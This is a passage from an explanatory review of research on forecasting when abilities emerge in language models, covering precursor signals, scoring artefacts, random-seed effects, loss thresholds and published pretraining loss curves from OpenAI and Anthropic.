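| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion tokens |

This supports the claim that the precursor comes first in realistic training, unlike in Muşat's simplified model. But it is weak evidence about lead time, because the ability could have appeared at any point before the next checkpoint. In the OLMo 2 case, that window is 20 billion tokens.

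Howe notes that all five Pythia series made the jump at the same token count, which would fit the idea that training settings determine the timing. This is weak evidence, because Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and all five jumps fall in that gap. The jumps could have been hundreds of steps apart without anyone being able to tell.

The smallest Pythia model also partly lost its induction heads later, with their best score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecast that an ability will appear therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

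### Monitors that went blind on grokking

Before working on language models, Howe tested forecasting on 466 grokking runs from earlier research. Some networks had learned modular arithmetic and others to recognise handwritten digits. In many runs Howe had changed the training procedure, which could change the time to generalisation by a factor of about 100.

Under ordinary training on the digit task, a monitor that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, it gave 18,000 steps of warning.

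The same approach failed when Howe fitted the monitor only to ordinary runs and then applied it to runs with a changed training procedure. The fitted monitor relied on background measurements, such as the overall size of the weights, to avoid false alarms, and the changes broke the usual link between those measurements and generalisation. A monitor based on weight size alone also failed, with a median lead of zero.

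A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on networks that only looked as if they were about to generalise. This trade-off complicates the monitoring of real training runs, because the measurements that prevent false alarms in familiar conditions can make the warning system useless when engineers change the training recipe, as they often do.

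Howe partly solved the problem by accepting the probe's alarm only when the size of the weights was in a range that earlier research had linked to generalisation. The combined test still gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no jumps in the changed runs. The method depended on knowing how grokking works in these networks, since thresholds fitted to one task did not work on the other.

On the arithmetic task, no monitor gave useful warning while keeping its false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Networks blocked from generalising showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before their jumps.

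Another signal seemed not to require such knowledge. It measured patterns in the network's activity without using the correct answers, and at first it gave a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe then repeated the test on new runs under rules fixed in advance. The signal went off even in runs where the network was blocked from generalising, and it responded mainly to Howe's changes to the training procedure. Without the blocked runs and the second test, the signal would have looked like the best result in the paper.

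### Forecasts from the training settings

A forecast can also come before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights. It predicts the step at which induction heads begin to form from the number of sequences in a batch, B, and the length of each sequence in tokens, C:

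steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the forecast is about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size lowers it by 23%, to about 2,170. Model size made no detectable difference.

Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. For batches of that size, the equation predicts that induction heads form after about 390 steps. Howe found almost no sign of induction at step 512 and strong induction heads at step 1,000, so the forecast is roughly right but somewhat early.

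Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between predicted and observed times when they measure time in tokens. That figure overstates the equation's accuracy because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so both the predicted and observed times include those settings. The equation still did very well in a stricter test, which predicted the step for models left out of the fitting. It usually explained between 80% and 90% of the variance.

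They also predicted whether induction heads would form at all. In 60 small models, the outcome depended mainly on two properties of the training text: how often a token recurs (F), and how often the same token follows it the second time (R). The boundary lies near

R = 0.156 × F^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form when 10% of positions contain a recurring token, that token has to be followed by the same token as before about 37% of the time. If only 1% of positions do, this has to happen about 89% of the time. An engineer could measure both rates in the data before training starts.

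Like other outside predictors, these forecasts need results from similar cases. On ordinary text, induction heads formed earlier when sequences were longer, partly because longer sequences contain more repetition. In the simplified task that Muşat and colleagues studied, longer sequences delayed induction heads, and the delay grew with the square of the number of items in the sequence. An equation fitted to one kind of data can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong on another kind.

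The equation also predicts the same formation time for every run with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues found little variation when they repeated six configurations with three random seeds each. Howe's precursor forecasts the remaining differences. The equation gives a rough estimate before training begins, and the precursor can refine it once most of the time before the heads form has passed.

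### Chance and attention patterns

For other abilities, random seeds matter much more. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. One test gave the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number.

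All the models in the two largest sizes eventually completed the string, but at widely varying times. Some of the smaller models never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a result that fits this, that the seed can determine whether a model acquires an ability at all. In one 410-million-weight model, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then quickly rose to about 0.6. Because the probability itself jumped, pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the sudden change.

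Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They copied the attention patterns of heads in the later checkpoint into the corresponding heads of the earlier one. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model already had nearly everything it needed, but a few heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

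Engineers couldn't use this method to forecast the jump, because it needs the right attention patterns from a later checkpoint, which wouldn't exist yet. But it shows a model can be very close to an ability while its output gives almost no sign of it.

Experiments on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the right attention pattern, support the same explanation. In one, transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps, but began to learn after about 100 steps when the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right tokens. In another, the researchers tracked how widely each head spread its attention. The attention of two heads narrowed just as the loss dropped, which would make this measure a nowcast.

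*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay about the same experiments, concludes that nobody can predict exactly when an ability will appear within a single run. Howe's results are an exception, at least for induction heads in small models. The two findings are compatible because the essay uses "random" to mean that the timing depends on the seed, and it rejects the idea that each training step is like a coin toss. If the jump depends on earlier events inside the network, someone who knows which events to watch may be able to forecast it, even if they can't predict its timing from the training settings.

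### Without a known precursor

Howe acknowledges that the language-model forecasts cover one ability, mostly in two-layer networks, and that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A company training a very large model usually has only one run, with no blocked versions for comparison. Howe suggests making blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability needs. This is possible in principle at any scale but would be expensive for the largest models.

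Howe is the paper's only author, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Replication should be fairly easy, because Howe released the code and ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Howe reports the failed predictions alongside the successful ones, which makes the results more credible, but the advance plans are in Howe's own repository rather than an outside registry.

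Forecasters can avoid needing a known precursor by looking for a change that comes before many different abilities. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and tracked how many directions their hidden states effectively varied in. This measure, which is similar to the spectral entropy used to study grokking, fell sharply early in training and then recovered. The low point always came before the network learned the harder tasks, but the network learned easy tasks during the fall, so there was no warning for those.

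The approach also seemed to work on a larger model. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the low point came about 49,000 training steps before the model could answer half of a set of logic questions. But the test used only 26 questions, and Billa found no such gap on easier benchmarks.

A long lead over anything learned several thousand steps later is easy to achieve with this measure, because in the small transformers it fell within the first 1,000 steps whatever the task. Billa found that the measure could not predict the order in which a network would learn its tasks. The measure also fell on every task in the smallest network, including multiplication, although that network never learned the hardest multiplication problems.

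## Abilities that appear only in larger models

Some abilities seem to be missing from every model below a certain size. An engineer watching for induction heads can test the same network every few steps, but anyone forecasting what next year's model will do can test only this year's models.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotting test scores against the amount of computation used in training. Models did no better than random guessing up to some scale, and much better beyond it. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The increase is abrupt partly because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest.

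In one case, forecasting clearly failed. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3, but only in the version with 540 billion weights.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They also warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance but two larger models from other families did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

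### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known objection came a year later from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

share of answers exactly right ≈ p^L

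For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second and fourth rows, the number of correct tokens rises by less than a fifth, but the number of correct answers rises more than fivefold. Mistakes aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula roughly matched the published curves.

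Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size.

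Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's most probable option is correct. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those rules, because widely used rules would account for many of the jumps anyway. Their experiment on image models is more convincing. They produced an apparent jump in performance by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

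Where this explanation is right, forecasting becomes much easier. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the error rate per token, from 20% to 10% to 5%. The next model should have an error rate of 2.5% and get about 78% (0.975^10) of ten-token answers exactly right. The forecaster needs only the smaller models' token probabilities and the length of the answer.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the models' scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities.

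### Replies to the mirage argument

Some tasks are only useful when done completely. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from a smoother measure. It adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. A measure found that late can't be used to forecast the jump.

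Other replies describe jumps that remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested for such jumps on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, C-Eval. The probability that their models assigned to the correct option stayed flat and then began to rise at the same point as accuracy.

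The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some of the jumps disappear, did improve before that point. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. Summed over four options, the score averages 1.5 for a model that puts all its confidence in a random option, and 0.75 for one that gives every option 25%. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the jump. The early improvement seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but it could have come from models learning to spread their confidence more evenly across the options.

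By 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation still held, but only in part. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists under different scores, prompts and subsets of the questions.

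Some researchers dispute what counts as emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the view that many of these abilities are only a consequence of in-context learning, meaning that larger models make better use of the examples in a prompt. Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence requires a new and simpler internal organisation, regardless of how abruptly an ability appears. The dispute matters less to forecasters, because an ability that arrives without warning is a problem whether or not it counts as emergent.

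### Two models of the same size, only one with the ability

Most plots of ability against size show a single model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and random seed. For one task, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each size.

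At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But a plot of one model per size could show a sudden jump, because one model came from the failing group and the next larger one from the successful group. Other random seeds gave a smooth line across the same sizes.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure.

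They found a similar split in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024). Training such models from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not even answer in the multiple-choice format.
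- With 10%, some still scored close to zero while others reached 25% or more, which is the score for guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

A model three times the size, Qwen2.5-1.5B, consistently scored at or above the guessing level with 10%. The jump is mainly in following a format, a fairly modest ability. The 80 versions shared nearly all of their starting weights, so they are only a rough substitute for 80 separate training runs.

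The losses on the MMLU answers split into two groups, while the pretraining losses formed a single smooth hump across the 80 versions. Pretraining loss may still have been related to success, but an engineer looking at the pretraining losses would have seen no sign that there were two kinds of model.

Random seeds limit how precisely model size can be used to forecast an ability. If 60% of models at some size learn the ability, the best forecast for the next one is a 60% chance, unless someone can look inside it during training. Baherwani and colleagues link such differences between runs to a few attention heads that find the right tokens in only some of them.

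The split could also provide an early warning. In the addition experiments, some models succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most did. A developer who trained many small models might find an ability in a few of them before it became common. But if only 5% of seeds succeed, 20 training runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, and developers seldom train a large model more than once.

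### Smooth loss made of sudden gains

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out mathematically how a smooth loss curve can average over many abruptly learned skills. They call the skills *quanta*, and suppose that a network either has one or lacks it and learns the most frequently used ones first. If the skills are ranked by use, the share of predictions that need skill number k is

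p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network with the first n skills has a loss of roughly

L = L∞ + C × n^−α

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of learning can remove and C is a constant. This is the smooth power law that researchers find in practice, although every step towards it is a jump.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that this can happen. It combined 500 of the parity problems used in research on hidden progress, each of which required the network to find the three relevant positions out of 100. The problems differed in frequency, with α set to 0.4. By the formula, the most common problem made up about 35% of the examples, the tenth most common about 1.4%, and the hundredth 0.05%. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average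 loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

In this model, the overall loss can be perfectly predictable without showing which skill comes next, but how often each skill is needed could show this. Michaud and colleagues suggest that when a model trains on fresh data, the time it takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. A skill needed in 0.1% of examples would then take ten times as long to learn as one needed in 1%. If the more common skill appeared at step 2,000, we would expect the rarer one around step 20,000.

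The results are messier for real language. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it dropped at several. They suggest this is because predicting most tokens takes several skills. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement would fit it. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills, let alone their frequencies.

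A follow-up, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), reports that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, fits published results somewhat better but also fails in some cases. Treating skills as all-or-nothing may be a simplification too. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build up internal features before they suddenly master a task. In such networks, a probe for those features might give some warning of the jump.

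### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

Du and colleagues proposed using pretraining loss instead of model size to study when abilities appear. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained.

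On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The four benchmarks are two pairs of similar tests. MMLU and C-Eval are both multiple-choice exams, and the other two are the maths word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation. This makes the similarity of the four thresholds, which Du and colleagues call surprising, less so.

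The threshold could serve as a warning. If earlier models began to solve word problems at a loss of 2.2, and a new model trained on the same data has reached 2.3, the ability is probably close. How useful the warning is depends on how well engineers can predict the loss. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic offer evidence on this.

Like other such warnings, a loss threshold depends on earlier cases. Du and colleagues found theirs, a loss of 2.2, from models that had already crossed it, and it cannot be used to predict at what loss the next ability will appear, or whether there will be one. Engineers also cannot apply the figure to a model with different training text or a different tokenizer, because the losses would not be comparable.

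Training runs with the same settings but different random seeds can differ in ability without forming separate groups in pretraining loss. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' findings if the seed matters mainly near the threshold. They did not report repeated runs with different seeds, so their results can't show whether it does.

### Counting rare successes

If small models succeed very occasionally, a forecaster can measure how often and extrapolate to larger models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering the same question until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice. If it takes 20,000 attempts to succeed once, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. The researchers stopped at about 100,000 attempts.

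They then assumed that the success rate P depends on the number of weights N as

P = exp(−cN^−α)

which has the same form as the exact-match formula, with the answer length absorbed into c. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the law becomes a straight line. Suppose, for example, that a model with 100 million weights succeeds 0.01% of the time, and one with a billion succeeds 2% of the time. The negative logarithms of these rates are 9.21 and 3.91, so the tenfold increase in size multiplied the logarithm by 0.425. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 1.66, which is a success rate of 19%. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the three models would score about 0, 2 and 19.

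Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.4 billion weights and used the smaller ones to predict how well the largest would write short programs. Before its training began, they predicted its score to within 0.05%. However, the forecast covered only a small increase in scale. The smaller models included one with 1.5 billion weights, so the largest model was only 1.6 times that size. Because they also increased the training text in proportion to size, training it took about 2.6 times the computation.

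The method doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide the rare real successes. On some other tasks, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, which doesn't fit the formula. Hu and colleagues call this *accelerated emergence*. A forecast based on the formula would be too low on those tasks, which is dangerous if the ability is harmful.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

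Fine-tuning is additional training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples bring the jump further forward. They used this pattern to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning:

1. They took saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion weights. With only a few examples in the prompt, these performed at or near the guessing level on the task.
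2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data and recorded the pretraining loss at which the ability appeared for each amount.
3. They fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve has the form E(D) = k(log D)^a + C, where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, a and C are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights, which did acquire the abilities. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. When they used all the checkpoints, the method succeeded on all four benchmarks.

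They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to find out how early they could have made each forecast. This is how much more computation the first model with the ability had used than the best model needed for a successful forecast:

| Benchmark | Lead, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
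| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This lead might be considerable in calendar time. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computation used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 4.3-fold lead in computation is about 19 months and a 1.9-fold lead is about eight months. Better training methods would shorten both, because the ability would then appear with less computation.

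The forecasting leads are somewhat overstated. The GSM8K figure counts the earliest successful forecast, although a forecast made with more data narrowly failed. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would become able to solve difficult programming problems at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of its largest model. They estimated that this would take 325 billion weights instead of 70 billion. Nobody has been able to check that forecast, because it would require a larger Llama 2.

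The jump occurred on all four benchmarks, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. Measuring them would require some tasks on which larger models still fail.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that ordinary training would have made later, or it may bring out an ability that the weaker model already has. In the second case, the result would reveal a present ability as well as forecast a later one, because anyone with access to the weaker model's weights could already bring the ability out.

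### Extrapolating benchmark scores

The easiest approach is to extend the trend in published scores. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that Barkan and colleagues also used. They first fitted a straight line relating release date to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert these ratings into benchmark scores.

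On older benchmarks, this two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models. Predicting the score from the release date alone gave an error of 12.5 points. These tests covered short periods, some only two months long.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best available agents would score 87% by January 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the best published results at the start of 2026. The forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. It was still much more accurate than assuming no progress, since the best public agent known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when they made the forecast, had scored 62%.

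Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecasts may have been too high because their curve assumes agents can eventually solve every problem. If some problems are faulty, scores will level off below 100%, and a forecast near the top of the range will be too high.

This success is weak evidence that sudden jumps can be forecast. Agents could already solve most of the problems in February 2025, so the forecast could extend a rising trend. When every model scores zero, a curve fitted to the scores gives almost no information about when they will rise. The uncertainty was already much larger for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

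Snell and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree. For abilities at which the smaller models did no better than guessing, Snell and colleagues could predict only as far as models trained with about four times the computation.

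### Readings of the system and predictions from outside

None of these methods involves asking a model what it or its successor will be able to do. They also can't measure the larger model, because it doesn't exist yet at the time of the forecast. In that sense they are all outside predictors, but they differ in how close they come to measuring the system itself.

Benchmark trends are the least direct evidence. They require only release dates, votes and published scores, so people outside the companies can use them, but they cannot detect an ability that has not yet affected any score. PassUntil and fine-tuning measure real behaviour in smaller models related to the future one, and can detect an ability before ordinary tests do. Both depend on the larger model being trained in much the same way.

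Pretraining loss measures the system itself if engineers take it from the model they are training, but the threshold used to interpret it comes from other models. Applying PassUntil to successive checkpoints of a single run could give a more direct measurement. A rise in the success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would be evidence of progress from the network itself, well before a normal test showed any. Hu and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so how much warning this would give within a run remains to be tested.

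## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Even if an ability reliably appears at a certain loss, engineers still have to predict when a model will reach that loss. Before late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how accurate such predictions are for the largest models, because companies seldom publish their losses. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November, giving the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

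### OpenAI's curve

Both curves cover only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show the loss of the *base model*, before later stages, especially reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems, write working code and act as an assistant.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on held-out code from its own codebase. It has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by OpenAI researchers, quotes one as saying "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

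The table lists the values that Pachocki links to particular models or abilities. The middle column converts each value to the probability that a model typically gives the correct next token, which is e^(−loss):

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
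| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because the better a program predicts a text, the less space it needs to store it. A token that the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a million tokens take about 1.43 million bits, and at 0.76 they take about 1.10 million.

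Pachocki thinks better compression is "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge". The expectation of more such capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress. Pachocki says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

Pachocki made this forecast in public before any such model came out, but didn't name an ability, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Leading models do something new and impressive every few months anyway, and a model at 0.69 probably will too. The evidence for the forecast is also thin, because Pachocki linked 0.76 to mathematics after the results were in, much as Du and colleagues found their loss threshold using models that had already crossed it.

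*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". That seems right, but outsiders could hardly have made such predictions while OpenAI kept the figures secret. Snell and colleagues did make such predictions on a different loss scale, for abilities they had named beforehand.

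*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki also forecast a burst of advances in training methods, similar to the earlier burst of results in mathematics, that could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast has a subject and a year, but it is still difficult to refute because it is only about what could happen.

### Limits for abilities nobody can name

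Since nobody knows what abilities models will have at lower losses, Pachocki proposes *common limits* on development. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to pass it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Then they would set the next limit.

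A limit of this kind can serve as an alarm even if no one knows what danger to expect. But someone still has to decide where to set it, and the curve gives little guidance. A limit at 0.70 would give no warning of a dangerous ability that appeared at 0.73.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they have no clear connection to specific safety tests, they miss gains from later training, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think developers should slow down now whatever ability comes next, so for their purposes the limit doesn't need to forecast anything.

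They also point out that a limit could itself cause a capability jump. If companies kept discovering better training methods during the limit, they could use all of them at once when it ended.

### A sevenfold acceleration

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed OpenAI's curve two days after it appeared, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast.

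The past trend in loss would have been a poor guide to its future. Someone who extended OpenAI's old trend from February to November 2026 would have expected a fall of about 0.017, whereas the new trend gives 0.117. At the old rate, a fall that large would have taken more than five years.

The early line also doesn't show how unevenly loss fell. Loss dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. As Mowshowitz points out, it then changed little through GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

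When OpenAI might reach Pachocki's window depends heavily on which trend continues. A model at 0.76 is 0.06 above the top of the window. Closing that gap would take less than five months at a decline of 0.156 a year, but almost three years at 0.022 a year.

Engineers inside a company can probably do better than this, because they know how much computation and data the next run will use. In the notes on the GPT-4.5 talk, an OpenAI researcher says that they can predict the loss on held-out text and that it "scales predictably". OpenAI's chart, however, shows losses by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would help show whether the recent fall came from larger training runs, which a company can plan, or from better methods, whose discovery it can't schedule.

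Some of the acceleration could also come from flawed measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. OpenAI tested every model on the same fixed set of code, so changes in the company's code can't explain the acceleration.

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the November model has a much lower loss and also scores well above Anthropic's best released model on a general index of ability. One model doesn't establish a trend, but this is some independent evidence that large recent falls in loss aren't limited to OpenAI's test.

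### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can "forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining". A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, so it has some notice of what the finished model will be like. In Howe's small language models, by comparison, the best loss threshold gave only 50 steps of warning. But loss forecasts the strength of the base model, and later training stages can add a great deal to it.

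To show how much they add, Kaplan compares loss with the *Anthropic ECI* (AECI), a general index of ability. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, on about 300 models. Anthropic introduced it in the system card (the safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

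The index uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. In the usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. For example, take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.2. A model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they have taken different tests.

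Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models. o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but comes third on the index. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and expected GPT-4.5 to be the strongest. Three Claude models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

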